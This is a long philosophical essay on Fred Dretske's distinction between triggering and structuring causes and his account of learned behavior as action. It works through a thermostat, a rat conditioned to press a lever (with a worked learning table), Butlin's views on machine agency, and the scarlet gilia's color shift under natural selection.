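# Triggering causes, structuring causes and learned behavior as action

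## The thermostat: what starts a process and what sets it up

The American philosopher Fred Dretske distinguished triggering causes from structuring causes to explain how thoughts govern what people and animals do. The triggering cause of a process is the event that starts it at a given moment. Its structuring cause is whatever arranged things beforehand so that an event of that kind has this effect rather than another. Dretske worked out the distinction in his book *Explaining Behavior* (1988) and used it to argue that a creature's movement is an action, governed by thought, when learning has given an internal state control of the movement because of what that state indicates about the creature's surroundings. Philosophers and psychologists have debated this claim using a small set of cases, including a thermostat, a rat at a lever, a plant, a sea slug, a person walking to a refrigerator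 and, later, neural networks that learn from rewards.

The claim bears on the old question of what separates an action from a movement that merely happens. A person who winks to catch someone's attention and a person who blinks involuntarily move their eyelids in much the same way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* distinguishes the two on the grounds that a wink is intentional and that people hold one another responsible for winks in a way they do not for blinks.

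The best-known modern answer is causal and goes back to a 1963 essay by Donald Davidson. On this view, an action is something that the agent's reasons cause, where a reason usually consists of a desire for some result and a belief about how to get it. A woman opens a window because she wants fresh air and thinks that opening the window will help. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, points out that this explanation does two things. It accounts causally for her doing this and not something else, and it shows what could be said for doing it from her own point of view, which Davidson called "rationalizing" the action. Rationalizing alone would not be enough. Suppose she also wanted to call down to a friend in the street. Both desires make sense of opening the window, so if she opened it for the air, something else has to make that the desire she acted on. Davidson's answer was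 that this desire caused what she did.

Dretske firmly agreed, writing in 1989 that if beliefs and desires made no causal difference to behavior, he could not see why they would be worth having. *Dretske and the causality of reasons*, a critical paper that quotes this remark, offers a counterexample. A man is setting off by bicycle to help a friend when his wife asks him to post a letter. Asked later why he posted it, he can properly mention that he was on his way to his friend's. Yet her request and his wish to do her a favor got him to the postbox, so the trip seems to be a reason that explains the errand without causing it. The example does show that people explain their actions by citing more than the belief and desire they acted on, but it damages the causal view less than the paper suggests. His wife would not have asked if he had stayed at home, so the trip is part of the errand's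 causal history, and posting the letter is still his action because he wished to do her a favor.

Dretske's own problem arises once we accept that reasons are causes. If a belief is a state of the brain, as he assumed, it can make a muscle contract without any great mystery, since brain states do that all the time. But a belief also has a content, which is what must be the case for it to be true, and the content may have nothing to do with the contraction. Dretske gave the example of a soprano whose high notes shatter a glass. Her words have a meaning, but the glass would have broken even if they had none. If beliefs work like that, a woman's belief that the room is stuffy does move her arm, but the fact that it is about the room plays no part in moving it.

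This worry is narrower than epiphenomenalism, the doctrine that bodily events cause mental events but mental events cause nothing. In the soprano problem the belief is a cause, but its content plays no causal role. Dretske asked whether the fact that something has a meaning could be a causally relevant fact about it. He did not expect meanings themselves to cause anything, since they are not events. Ludwig observes that the 1988 book mixed two problems, as Dretske later acknowledged. The first is that a complete neurophysiological explanation seems to leave no room for an explanation in terms of reasons. The second is that content depends on how the brain is related to things outside it, and it is hard to see how such a relation could affect a muscle. Dretske came to think that his account should mainly address the second problem, although much of the book's argument concerns the first.

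### Behavior as a process

Before looking for a cause, Dretske changed what was to be explained. "My arm rose" and "I raised my arm" report different facts, because my arm may also rise when somebody else lifts it. Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, illustrate Dretske's distinction with a rat's paw. The rat has pressed the lever if some internal state, C, brings the paw down, but it has done nothing if an experimenter moves the paw. Behavior, in Dretske's sense, is the whole process in which C causes the movement, M. The movement is the visible product of that process and is not behavior on its own.

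This changes what a good answer must contain. The answer to "Why did her arm rise?" is the cause of an event, M. That cause is C, together with whatever nerves and muscles lie between them. The answer to "Why did she raise it?" must explain why C causes M, and citing C only identifies one end of that process. Similarly, someone can know that striking the match lit it and still wonder why striking lights matches. A physiologist could therefore trace every impulse from the brain to the shoulder, and so completely explain why the arm rose, without explaining why that internal state produces that movement, which is what Dretske hoped reasons could explain.

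The definition is broad enough to include involuntary blinks and much of what machines do, since these have internal causes. It also covers more than bodily motion. On Ludwig's reading of Dretske, lifting a cup is a process that starts with C causing an arm movement and continues outside the body until the cup is in the air. A process can therefore be behavior without being an action. Whether it is an action depends on why C causes M, and in particular on whether thought is part of the explanation.

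### Two causes of one process

An old-fashioned thermostat contains a bimetallic strip, made of two bonded metals that expand at different rates, so the strip bends as its temperature changes. When the room cools to 68 degrees Fahrenheit, the bending strip closes an electrical circuit, and current flows to the furnace and lights it. In Dretske's notation, F is the room's being at 68 degrees, C is the state of the strip, and M is the lighting of the furnace. The thermostat's turning on the furnace is the process in which C causes M. The thermostat even has something that corresponds to a desire, since the strip closes the circuit only when the room is colder than the temperature somebody has chosen on the dial.

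When a room gets cold and the thermostat turns on the furnace, the fall in temperature is the triggering cause, the event that starts the process. It does not explain why the thermostat turned on the furnace and not, in Ludwig's example, the washing machine. That happened because an electrician, perhaps years earlier, ran a wire from the thermostat to the furnace. The electrician's work is the structuring cause. The wiring does not explain why the furnace came on this evening, since it was the same all summer while the furnace stayed off, and the cold would have started the washing machine if the thermostat had been wired to that instead.

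*Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* (Dretske, 2004) uses the example of a computer's cursor. Moving the mouse is the triggering cause of the cursor's movement, and the hardware and programming are the structuring causes. If a programmer changes the software so that the same hand movement scrolls the page, the trigger is the same but the effect is different. If the software stays the same and the user's hand lies still, nothing happens. Being able to vary each cause while holding the other fixed is strong evidence that there are two.

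Lockery and Stich imagine sitting in a friend's house on a warming day when the garage door opens by itself. The friend can explain that the rising temperature bent the strip in a thermostat, which closed a circuit and started the motor. The guests would still be baffled, however detailed the physics, because they want to know why anyone connected a thermostat to a garage door. Perhaps opening the door cools the house, perhaps it lets the dog out in warm weather, or perhaps it is a joke. The physical sequence that day is the same in all three cases, so more detail about it can't show which one is true. Conversely, a friend who knows the door opens for the dog may have no idea what started the motor at ten in the morning, before the sun had reached the thermostat's wall.

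The phrase "structuring cause" is ambiguous. Philosophy by the Way (2013), a blog that discusses Dretske's distinction, notes that he let it cover either the background conditions that enable one thing to cause another (the thermostat's wiring) or the earlier event that brought those conditions about (the electrician's installing it). His 2004 summary uses it both ways within a few lines, defining structuring causes as events and then giving hardware and programming conditions as the example. The ambiguity is harmless for a thermostat, but it matters for Dretske's theory of action, because the conditions are present when the behavior occurs and the event that produced them may be long past. When he explains behavior by reasons, the structuring cause he relies on is a past history of learning, and critics have doubted that something so remote can explain a person's behavior now. From here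 on, "structuring cause" means the earlier event or process that set up the conditions.

Ludwig adds that the electrician's movements, a structuring cause of the heating, were also a triggering cause, since they set off the process that ended with the thermostat's connection to the furnace. An event is a triggering or structuring cause only relative to a particular effect.

The structuring question is easiest to keep in mind as a contrast: why does C cause M rather than M\*, where M\* is any other movement the system might have made, including none? In ordinary speech, tone of voice marks the contrast. "Why did the furnace come on at *six*?" contrasts six o'clock with five, and the temperature of the room answers it. "Why did the *furnace* come on?" contrasts the furnace with the garage door and the doorbell, and the temperature doesn't answer that. Applied to a person, the question is why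 this internal state raised her arm when the same state might, in a differently organized body, have set her foot tapping or done nothing.

Philosophers dispute whether this was the right question to ask. Figdor (2003), in *Can mental representations be triggering causes?*, reports a widespread complaint that Dretske explained why a type of mental state causes one type of motion and not another, when people wanted to know what content contributes on each particular occasion. Pacherie is more sympathetic, arguing in *The Causal Role(s) of Intentions* that the distinction between triggering and structuring causes may help show how physical and mental explanations can complement each other. But structuring causes can also be described in physical terms. The electrician's work can be described in terms of pliers and copper, and a neurophysiologist can ask how a particular nerve pathway came to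 be there. Asking about structuring causes instead of triggering ones makes room for meaning only if, in some systems at least, the answer has to mention what an internal state means.

### What the bimetallic strip represents

Dretske built meaning out of something that has nothing mental about it, which he called indication. Smoke indicates fire. A wide fifth ring in a tree trunk indicates that the tree grew vigorously in its fifth year. The relation is a reliable correlation, and Dretske understood "reliable" strictly. As Ludwig states the definition, C indicates F just in case

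P(F | C, K) = 1,

where K stands for certain background conditions that one holds fixed. Given the indicator and the background, the condition is certain. (Lockery and Stich say only that the two must be "strongly correlated", which is looser and would let in exceptions.) Stich (1990), in *Building Belief*, gives the same idea as a conditional: if F had not occurred, C would not have occurred either. Dretske's example was his doorbell, which would not be ringing unless someone was at the door.

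The dependency can be local. In a neighborhood where animals regularly press the doorbell buttons, a ringing bell does not indicate a visitor, because it can ring when no one is at the door. Indication cannot be false, so it cannot be the whole of meaning. People have false beliefs, and any theory of belief has to allow for them.

Indication alone also can't determine what something represents, because one thing can indicate many others. In a dry climate, a wide tree ring indicates both good growth and high rainfall. A car's fuel gauge indicates how much fuel is in the tank, but it equally indicates the downward force on the bolts that hold the tank to the frame and the amount of current in the wires that lead to the gauge. It is a fuel gauge because its makers and users have given it the job of indicating fuel.

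Dretske called this job a function and used it to define representation. An internal state represents F when it has the function of indicating F. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, he had already used function in his 1981 book on information to separate the causes that fix content from incidental ones, and the 1988 book refined this. The thermostat's strip bends with heat, so its curvature would indicate temperature even if the strip were lying in a drawer. Once an engineer has built the strip into a thermostat, it has the function of indicating the temperature of the room, and so it represents that temperature.

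Once the strip has the function of indicating the room's temperature, it can misrepresent that temperature. If a lit candle is placed under the thermostat on a freezing night, the strip bends as it would in a warm room, and the furnace stays off. The strip still indicates the temperature of the air around it, which is hot, but it misrepresents the room, which is cold. In general, a representation's content is the condition it has the function of indicating, and the representation is false when it occurs without that condition.

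Dretske sorted representational systems by where their functions come from. Some are purely conventional, as when a football coach draws a cross on a blackboard to stand for a player, where a circle would have done as well. Instruments such as fuel gauges and thermostats depend on both nature and convention, because people choose what an instrument is supposed to indicate, but only from among the things it does indicate. In natural systems, above all animals, indicators have functions that nobody assigned to them. Neural detectors in a frog, for example, may have the function of indicating edible bugs, and if they do, they can misrepresent a moving shadow as a bug.

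Meaning would explain behavior if the fact that C indicates F helped explain why C causes M. In the soprano's case, nothing connects the meaning of what she sings to the breaking of the glass. In the thermostat, the engineer connected the strip to the furnace switch because the strip indicates temperature, so what the strip indicates helps explain why it causes the furnace to switch on. This answers the contrastive question, since a strip that indicated humidity would have gone into some other appliance.

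The engineer chose the strip only partly because it indicates temperature. A lump of iron also warms and cools with the room, but no one would use it as a switch because it does not move enough to open and close a circuit. The engineer also needed the strip's shape to change with temperature in a way that could operate a contact. Some would go further and attribute the choice entirely to this orderly change of shape. But Dretske needed only the claim that the engineer would have chosen differently if the strip had not indicated temperature, which seems safe.

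### Why the thermostat does not act

Like everyone else, Dretske did not think that a thermostat turns on the furnace as an action of its own, for its own reasons. Yet the thermostat might seem to have everything he was looking for. It has an internal state with a content that can be false, the state causes a movement, and what the state indicates helps to explain why it causes that movement. Dretske granted that an indicator with this sort of role has "genuine (albeit derived) meaning".

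The problem is that what the strip indicates affects the wiring only through the engineer's beliefs about the strip and his wish to make something that keeps houses warm. If he mistakenly believes that a strip bends with temperature, he will connect it to the furnace just as he would a good one. If a strip does bend with temperature but no engineer has noticed, none will connect it to a furnace.

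A competent engineer who has tested the strip on the bench believes it indicates temperature because it does, so the indicating is a real link in the causal chain that leads to the wiring. This is why the strip's meaning is more than a manner of speaking. But the chain runs through the engineer's beliefs, so the explanation takes for granted what Dretske set out to explain, namely how a belief can have an effect because of its content. Lockery and Stich make this point about the case, noting that a person did the structuring and that this person's own beliefs and goals remain unexplained.

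In *Explaining Behavior*, Dretske compared a thermostat to a duke who stands up because the queen has entered the room. In each case an outside event causes an internal state that represents it, the state operates a motor or a switch, and one can ask why it has that effect and not another. *Dretske and the causality of reasons* objects that the likeness is an accident of English. In Dutch, the conjunction *doordat* fits the thermostat but not the duke, while *aangezien*, which suggests somebody who considers what to do, fits the duke but not the thermostat. The paper concludes that the duke's reason is not a cause in the same sense as the drop in temperature. Its evidence supports only the weaker claim that Dutch speakers distinguish agents from mechanisms. Dretske wanted to distinguish them too. He thought the difference lay in how the internal state came to control the movement, which is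 compatible with both being cases of causation.

The paper's other objection to the comparison is that a queen is not like a temperature. A woman is a queen only as long as people treat her as one, and the duke helps to keep her one by standing up. If she has just lost her throne, his rising or staying seated may itself be a political act. It is hard to see why this should prevent a state of the duke from indicating that the queen has come in, given a settled monarchy. A ringing bell, similarly, can indicate a visitor only where people use doorbells in the usual way. In the middle of a revolution the monarchy is no longer settled, so the duke's state no longer indicates that the queen has come in. This limits where the account applies, perhaps seriously for courts and parliaments, but the account still covers the duke on an ordinary evening.

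Dretske wrote in 1985 that machines, including the most sophisticated computers of the day, "do lack something that is essential" to being a rational agent. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who quotes the remark, rejected this contrast between people and machines. He held that the meaning of human thoughts is no more original than the meaning of an instrument's states, so the thermostat's dependence on a designer would not set it apart from the duke. To defend his position, Dretske needed a case in which an internal state comes to control a movement because of what it indicates, without anyone who understands what it indicates arranging this. He thought that learning was such a case.

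## The rat at the lever: how learning can make a movement an action

Dretske's main example, in chapter 4 of *Explaining Behavior*, was operant conditioning, in which an animal learns to repeat what has brought it a reward. A hungry rat is in a Skinner box, a cage with a lever, a lamp and a food dispenser. As Stich describes the wiring, when the experimenter closes one switch, the lamp lights and a second switch closes, connecting the lever to the dispenser. Pressing the lever then delivers a piece of food, but does nothing while the lamp is off. After the usual training, the rat presses the lever as soon as the lamp comes on.

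Each of these presses has an ordinary triggering explanation. The lamp came on, light reached the rat's eyes, and nerve impulses travelled to the brain and from there to the paw. Dretske wanted the structuring cause, which explains why the brain state produced by the light now brings the paw down on the lever, when the same state did not move the paw before training. Training is obviously part of the explanation, but Dretske claimed that the explanation also has to mention what the brain state indicates.

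### How an indicator becomes a belief

Before training begins, some state of the rat's brain already occurs when the lamp is on and not otherwise. The eye and a series of nerve cells lie between the lamp and that state, so the state can indicate that the lamp is on only if indication is preserved at each step. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, argued that it is, and called this the xerox principle. If C carries the information that B has occurred, and B carries the information that A has, then C carries the information that A has, just as a good copy of a copy still shows the original.

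He insisted on a probability of 1 partly to protect this principle. If 0.9 were enough, two links of 0.91 each would pass, but the chain they form could have a probability of only about 0.83 and fail. The strict definition matters for what the state means, but a looser correlation would be enough for learning to connect the state to the paw. A state that occurred with the lamp nine times in ten would still coincide with food far more often than a state that occurred at random.

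In Lockery and Stich's account, none of the states that indicate the light makes the rat press at first. Eventually the rat happens to press the lever while the light is on, and food arrives. Pressing in the dark brings no food, and neither does sniffing or scratching in the light. Over many repetitions, a connection forms between a state that indicates the light and the mechanism that moves the paw. Dretske called this recruitment, meaning that learning gives an indicator control of a movement because of what it indicates.

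Recruitment determines both which indicator and which movement are connected. Lockery and Stich picture an animal with several indicators and several possible movements, any of which learning might have connected. The experimenter has made food depend on one stimulus and one movement, so learning connects only that pair. The indicator of the light causes a press rather than a scratch because pressing brought food. An indicator of the floor's temperature doesn't cause the press because the floor's temperature made no difference to whether pressing brought food.

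Dretske argued that once learning has recruited the state because of what it indicates, the state has the function of indicating it. The state now represents the light as being on, although its exact content is harder to specify because it also indicates that the second switch is closed. Dretske took the idea that beliefs are maps "by means of which we steer" from the philosophers Frank Ramsey and David Armstrong. The rat's state fits this description because it has a content and the rat uses it to guide its behavior. Dretske therefore counted it as a belief, or at least what Lockery and Stich call a proto-belief.

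An internal map can be wrong. If an experimenter stimulates the relevant part of a trained rat's brain while the box is dark, the state that light normally produces occurs and the rat presses the lever. Dretske's 1983 paper already allowed for this case, because it held that learning gives an internal structure the role of carrying certain information, and that a belief is false when the structure occurs without carrying that information.

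### Four trials with a light and a tone

A small calculation shows why it matters what the state indicates. Suppose the rat has two internal states, one that occurs when a light is on and one that occurs when a tone sounds. Each has a weight, a number that measures how strongly the state drives the paw towards the lever, and both weights start at 0. On each of four trials the rat happens to press. Food comes only if the light is on, and counts as a reward of 1; no food counts as 0. After each trial, the weight of every state that was present changes by

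0.2 × (reward − sum of the weights of the states present).

The weight of an absent state stays the same. The rule makes large changes to the weights of present states when the reward is far from their sum, and small changes when the two nearly match.

| Trial | States present | Reward | Sum of weights before | Change to each state present | Light's weight after | Tone's weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
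| 1 | light | 1 | 0 | +0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | tone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 3 | light and tone | 1 | 0.2 | +0.16 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| 4 | tone | 0 | 0.16 | −0.032 | 0.36 | 0.128 |

The tone's state gained some weight on trial 3 only because the tone was present when food came with the light. On trial 4 the tone sounded alone, no food came, and the state lost part of that gain. If the rat goes through the same four trials five times, the weights reach about 0.85 for the light and 0.08 for the tone. With more repetitions they approach 1 and 0.

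The same four trials can be run with the contingency reversed, so that food comes only with the tone. The light alone brings no food, so its weight stays at 0. The tone alone brings food, and its weight rises to 0.2. When both are present, each gains 0.16, which brings the tone to 0.36 and the light to 0.16. The last trial, a tone with food, adds 0.2 × (1 − 0.36) = 0.128 to the tone's weight, which finishes at 0.488 against the light's 0.16. The rat, its brain states and the learning rule are the same as before, but the tone's state now has the stronger influence on the paw's movement.

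We can also change the rat instead of the box. If a rat's nerves were crossed, the state that normally occurs with a light would occur with a tone, and vice versa. In the original box, where food comes with the light, the arithmetic in the table would still hold, but the state that indicates the tone in a normal rat would finish at 0.36. So how much control the same physical state gets depends on what it indicates. This is the dependence Dretske needed, and it parallels the engineer's choice of a strip for the thermostat.

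Learning can also give a state control of a movement regardless of what the state indicates. Suppose food follows every press, whether or not the lamp or the speaker is on. The four trials then leave the light's state at 0.32 and the tone's at 0.456, and the tone's is higher only because the tone was present more often. Both states now drive the paw as a result of learning, but any state that happened to be present would have gained in the same way. The fact that the light's state indicates light played no part in its recruitment, so on Dretske's account the rat has not acquired a belief that the light is on.

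The final weights depend on which state kept occurring when food came, and the light's state did so because it correlates with the light and the light correlates with food. If either correlation is broken, the weights come out differently. This holds even though the rule contains nothing about meaning. On each trial a state is present, food has some effect on the brain, and a connection grows stronger or weaker. Each of these changes has a physiological triggering cause. The arithmetic is an idealization, and whether nervous systems learn in anything like this way is a question for physiology.

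### The experimenter and the engineer

The thermostat fell short because what the strip indicates affected the wiring only through an engineer's beliefs. The Skinner box also has an engineer, who decided that food should come when the lamp is on and wired the switches accordingly.

But the experimenter wired the lamp to the dispenser and wired nothing in the rat. He need not know which brain state indicates the light, or even that one does. His beliefs explain why light goes with food, but the connection from the indicator to the paw formed through the rat's own encounters with light and food. The rat would have learned the same thing if a wiring fault had linked the lamp to the dispenser.

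Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, gives the example of a bird that pecks at red pellets while exploring its surroundings, finds them palatable, and comes to eat them selectively. For this to happen, its visual system must enter a certain kind of state when red pellets are in view, and that state must come to cause pecking. Pecking is rewarded when the state occurs simply because the red things taste good. The example involves no wiring between a signal and a reward, and the taste of a pellet does not depend on anyone's opinion of what the bird's visual states indicate.

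### What the rat wants

We ordinarily explain an action by citing a desire as well as a belief. The woman who thought that opening the window would help also wanted fresh air, and a rat that believes the light is on has no reason to press unless it wants something that pressing brings. In Chapter 5 of *Explaining Behavior*, Dretske looks for the desire in the learning process. Food strengthened the connection between the light's state and the paw only because the rat was in a condition in which food has that effect.

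Dretske identified the desire with this receptivity. According to Ludwig, Dretske defined a pure desire for a result R as the tendency for an indicator to become connected to a movement when making that movement in the indicator's presence leads to R. A pure desire does not depend on a belief about means, unlike the desire to go to the kitchen because there is food there.

In the worked example, the rat's receptivity determines how much a piece of food counts. For a rat that has just eaten its fill, the food may count for nothing. Every reward in the table is then 0 and both weights stay at 0, although the lamp is still paired with food and the brain state still indicates the lamp. For a rat with a moderate appetite, the food might count for 0.5, and the four trials would leave the weights at 0.18 and 0.064, half their former values. So what the state indicates cannot by itself explain why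 the rat presses. The explanation must also mention that pressing led to something the rat was receptive to at the time.

The two halves of the explanation therefore explain different things. The rat presses only when the light is on because the state that controls its paw indicates that the light is on. It presses, rather than scratching or turning in circles, because pressing led to food and the rat was receptive to food. A rat in the same box that was thirsty but not hungry would have had no use for the food.

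We explain more by saying that the rat learned to press because it wanted food than by saying that food strengthened pressing, even if wanting food is just being such that food strengthens the behavior that led to it. This receptivity to food is a general condition of the animal and is not tied to the lever. The same hungry rat would learn to pull a chain or turn left in a maze if that brought food. So we can predict from its desire for food what it would learn in other boxes, which we could not do from a record of its lever pressing alone.

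The definition is less complete as an account of what moves the rat today. It concerns how connections form, but hunger ordinarily also affects whether a trained animal presses. Stich specifies that a *hungry* rat presses when the light goes on. The weights in the example leave this out, since a weight of 0.36 would drive the paw just as strongly after a large meal. An account of the press itself must include the rat's present hunger as a cause, acting together with the state that indicates the light. Experiments on habit are relevant here because a heavily trained animal may go on pressing for food it no longer wants.

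### When an output is an action

In 1993 and 1999, Butlin notes, Dretske described action as behavior that thought "controls" or "governs". In *Machines, plants and animals* (1999), he stressed that having thoughts and doing things is not enough to make a creature an agent, because its thoughts must explain what it does. Butlin condenses the account into three conditions for a type of output to be an action:

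1. The system has internal states of some type that correlate with a feature of its environment.
2. The system learns to produce outputs of that type when it is in those states.
3. This learning happens in part because the states correlate with that feature.

A particular output is then an action when one of these states causes it through the route that learning established. An output here can be a peck, a press or something a machine prints on a screen.

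The thermostat has an internal state that correlates with temperature, but it has learned nothing. The rat that gets food for every press has learned to press when its internal state for the light is present, but the state's correlation with the light doesn't explain why it learned this. Butlin stresses that it isn't enough for a thought to cause the behavior, because the thought's content might play no part, just as the meaning of the soprano's song plays no part in breaking the glass.

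The test for particular outputs sorts some cases sensibly. If an experimenter passes a current through the nerves of a trained rat's leg and the paw comes down on the lever, the movement looks like a learned press, but the learned route did not produce it, so it is not an action. If the experimenter instead stimulates the rat's brain in the dark, causing the state that the light normally causes, and the rat presses the lever, the movement comes about through the learned route. The press is then an action based on a false belief. That seems right, because we still count what people do on false beliefs as action.

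When the rat first pressed the lever with the lamp on, no learned connection brought its paw down, so on this account that press was not an action, or at least not one governed by a belief about the light. The rat may have been doing something else on purpose, such as exploring, but that purpose would have to come from earlier learning, and at some point in its life the rat had not yet learned anything. A newborn animal's first movements are therefore not actions. This is easier to accept for kicks and twitches than for a young animal's first attempts to reach its mother.

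There is no sharp boundary between the first press and the trained one. In the table, the light's weight rises from 0 to 0.2 to 0.36 and would go on rising, and the contrast with the tone emerges gradually over trials. Dretske wrote that the internal state acquires a genuine meaning "at the very moment" when what it indicates acquires explanatory relevance, but the table shows no such moment. Butlin, writing about machines that learn from rewards, says that they become agents gradually, because learning comes to play a greater part in explaining what they do. The same seems true of the rat.

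### Does the belief arrive too late?

Ludwig objects that the rat's state acquires its function too late to explain how it came to move the paw. On Dretske's account, the state gets the function of indicating light when learning recruits it to move the paw, so it is already moving the paw by the time it has the function. The earlier fact that the state indicated the light explains the connection between the state and the movement. But a belief is a representation, and indicating is not yet representing, so the state's being a belief with a certain content explains nothing about the connection. Ludwig concludes that Dretske has not shown that reasons are causally relevant to behavior.

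He is right about the order, and Dretske concedes this when he says that the state acquires its function by being recruited because of what it indicates. The question is how much this weakens Dretske's account. Being sunburn does not cause a patch of skin to be red, since the patch counts as sunburn only because the sun caused it. Even so, "it's red because it's sunburn" is a good explanation, because we learn from it that exposure to the sun was responsible. In the same way, we could learn from "the rat pressed because it believed the light was on" that a state came to control the rat's paw because it indicated the light.

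Ludwig considers a reply of this kind, on which mentioning a belief points us to the earlier facts that did the causing. He finds it mysterious why we would then talk about beliefs at all, when we could mention the earlier indicating directly. With the rat, the reason is that we usually have no access to its history of trials. Somebody who never saw the training can still form a good idea of what the rat believes and wants by switching the lamp on and off for a few minutes and watching it. Talk of beliefs lets us convey that there was a history of the right kind without knowing the details.

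Dretske set out to show that the content of a thought makes a difference to what a creature does, but this reply lets him claim only that the relation from which the content derives made a difference to how the creature came to be organized. On this account, the content itself has no effect of its own on each occasion. The reply does give a better answer to readers who thought the trouble with the soprano was that meaning had no place anywhere in the explanation.

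### How much the argument claims

The conditions do not require the rat to be conscious of the light or to weigh pressing the lever against other things it might do. Butlin calls his subject minimal agency, the most basic difference between things that act and things that do not. He points out that people also make plans, work together, feel emotions and reflect on their own motives, but none of these seems essential to minimal agency. Dretske's argument is best read in the same way, as an account of how a physical system can come to act for rudimentary reasons. If it succeeds, an animal can act in this minimal sense even if it never deliberates.

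Some philosophers will accept all this but deny that the rat has beliefs. Lockery and Stich concluded that Dretske's notion of representation is useful in animal psychology but a poor model for human thought. Their conclusion would limit how far the account applies to people, but not to the rat. Butlin objects that the conditions are too easy to satisfy, since a program that learns to label photographs appears to meet them. Neither criticism refutes the more modest claim that, in learning like the rat's, what an internal state indicates can help to explain what it does.

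Dretske went further and made learning necessary. Butlin calls this a central claim of the theory, and nothing can satisfy the theory's conditions without learning. This led Dretske to write in 1993 that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible, because genuine intelligence has to be a product of learning and nothing artificial could be one. Butlin finds this surprising, since *Explaining Behavior* itself mentions learning in connectionist systems, which are networks of simple units whose connections change with training. The remark makes sense for a machine whose designer fixed every connection, like the thermostat, but it is hard to see why it should hold for a machine that starts with arbitrary connections and adjusts them in response to what happens to it.

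The rat example shows at most that learning is one way for an internal state to gain control of a movement because of what it indicates. There might be other ways, so the example cannot establish the stronger claim. The reason for excluding the thermostat does not apply to natural selection, which has no beliefs. Selection can also favor an internal state that reliably accompanies something in the environment and produces a useful response to it. Dretske answered that selection explains why creatures with such a state exist, not what the state does in any one of them. Dennett was not satisfied, and asked in 1991 why the connection between environment, internal state and behavior has to come from learning rather than from evolution or design.

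## The scarlet gilia: why inherited responses are left out

Dretske's example of a useful but unlearned response, in *Machines, plants and animals* (1999), was the color change of the scarlet gilia. This wildflower of western North America changes the color of its flowers at the height of summer. According to *Effects of nitrogen on floral scent and other reproductive traits*, a gilia usually spends two to ten years or more as a rosette of leaves. It then flowers once, for four or five weeks, and dies. It produces about 80 to 150 flowers, which are red and tubular and suit hummingbirds, but in some places the hummingbirds migrate before the flowering season ends.

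### The field study

Paige and Whitham (1985), in *Individual and population shifts in flower color by scarlet gilia*, found that individual plants and whole populations shifted from darker to lighter flowers during the season, at the same time as the hummingbirds left. The remaining pollinator, a hawkmoth, preferred lighter flowers. Plants that shifted reproduced more successfully than those that did not.

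Paige and Whitham studied the plant for three years on Fern Mountain, near Flagstaff, Arizona, according to Awkward Botany's blog post *Year of Pollination*. The flowers there changed from red to pink, and some lost their color altogether. Paige and Whitham also considered whether the color change was driving the hummingbirds away. It apparently wasn't, because *Penstemon barbatus*, another plant with red, tubular, nectar-rich flowers, was available throughout the migration and the birds left anyway. No gilia shifted from light to dark, and in populations where the hummingbirds stayed, the flowers kept their color.

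Comparing plants that shifted with plants that didn't could mislead, since a vigorous plant might be more likely both to shift and to set seed. But hawkmoths prefer paler flowers, which supports the simpler explanation that these flowers get more visits once the birds have gone. Dretske needed only an inherited response that helps the plant, and the gilia's seems to be one.

*Molecular Control of Flower Colour Change in Angiosperms*, a review of flowering plants in general, lists the breakdown and synthesis of pigments and shifts in acidity inside the cells among the causes of such changes. Something in the gilia has to start these processes at the right time. Butlin infers that the plant has an internal state that correlates with the season and causes the change. The state might instead respond to a lack of hummingbird visits, which would explain equally well why flowers don't fade where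 the birds stay. Moving plants from Fern Mountain to such a place would help to show which explanation is right. Either way, the plant has an internal state C that indicates something about its surroundings and causes a movement M, where "movement" covers any output.

### What selection explains

The botanists said that the plant changes color "in order to" attract pollinators. Dretske objected to this wording in a passage quoted in Bauer's *Normativity without Artifice* (2007): "The plants would change color whether or not their behavior succeeded in attracting pollinators." By contrast, a rat would not have learned to press if pressing had never brought food.

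Some of what a gilia does, however, depends on how well it has attracted pollinators. Paige and Whitham (1987), in *Flexible life history traits*, found that when pollinators were scarce and fruit set had fallen by 30 to 40 percent, plants that normally reproduce once shifted to reproducing repeatedly. Wild tobacco is similarly flexible. It normally opens its flowers at night for hawkmoths, which pollinate it but also lay eggs that hatch into leaf-eating larvae. According to an article on a Dartmouth website, Kessler and colleagues found that plants damaged by larvae begin to open their flowers in the morning, when hummingbirds visit instead, and that the hormone jasmonic acid drives the change.

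These plants respond to past success or failure, but they have not learned to do so. The link between poor pollination and a second flowering existed in the gilia before its first flower opened. Poor pollination triggers the response but does not help build the link. So Dretske's case has to rest on how the link between C and M came about, not just on whether success or failure affects what a plant does.

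Dretske answers that selection explains why such creatures exist, but not what the state does in any one of them. The same is true of the gilia. Plants whose seasonal state makes their flowers fade are common because they left more offspring. But any one plant's genes would have built the connection between that state and fading even if the state had never indicated anything useful during the plant's life.

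This argument relies on a view of selection that the philosopher Elliott Sober defended in *The Nature of Selection* (1984). Sober imagined a classroom that admits only children who can read at a certain level. The entrance test explains why everyone in the room can read that well, but not why any one child can, because the test didn't teach them to read.

Suppose that half the plants in a population shift color and leave 1.2 offspring each on average, while the rest leave 0.8. If offspring always resemble their parents, shifters make up 60 percent of the next generation, 69 percent of the one after that, and about 98 percent after ten generations. The population has changed, but no plant in it has acquired or lost the trait.

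In papers from 1988 and 1995, Karen Neander argued that Sober's picture fits a single round of sorting but leaves out the effects of selection over many generations. A complex trait needs several genetic changes. When selection spreads the first change, the next is more likely to occur in an organism that already has the first.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that fading properly takes two mutations, A and B, and that A alone helps a little. In a population of 100,000 plants, B arises afresh in one plant per generation. While only 10 plants carry A, the chance that B arises in one of them is 1 in 10,000. Once selection has spread A to 90,000 plants, the chance is 9 in 10. (This ignores sexual reproduction, which would also bring A and B together.) Selection has made a plant with both mutations 9,000 times more likely to arise in that generation, so it seems to be part of the reason why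 a plant has both.

A defender of Sober can reply that this explains only why *some* plant has both mutations, not why a particular plant has them. If selection had never spread A, that plant's parents would probably not have existed, so the plant would not have existed either. Selection therefore did not make the difference between that plant having the trait and lacking it. This reply assumes that a plant could not have had different parents. Many philosophers accept the assumption, but it would be strange if whether plants act depended on it.

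I think Dretske's position holds even if he loses this dispute. Suppose Neander is right that selection helps to explain why this gilia is wired as it is. Similar states in the plant's ancestors still did the indicating that mattered, and nothing that the state indicated to this plant helped to wire it. The rat's state, by contrast, came to control the paw through trials that the same rat went through.

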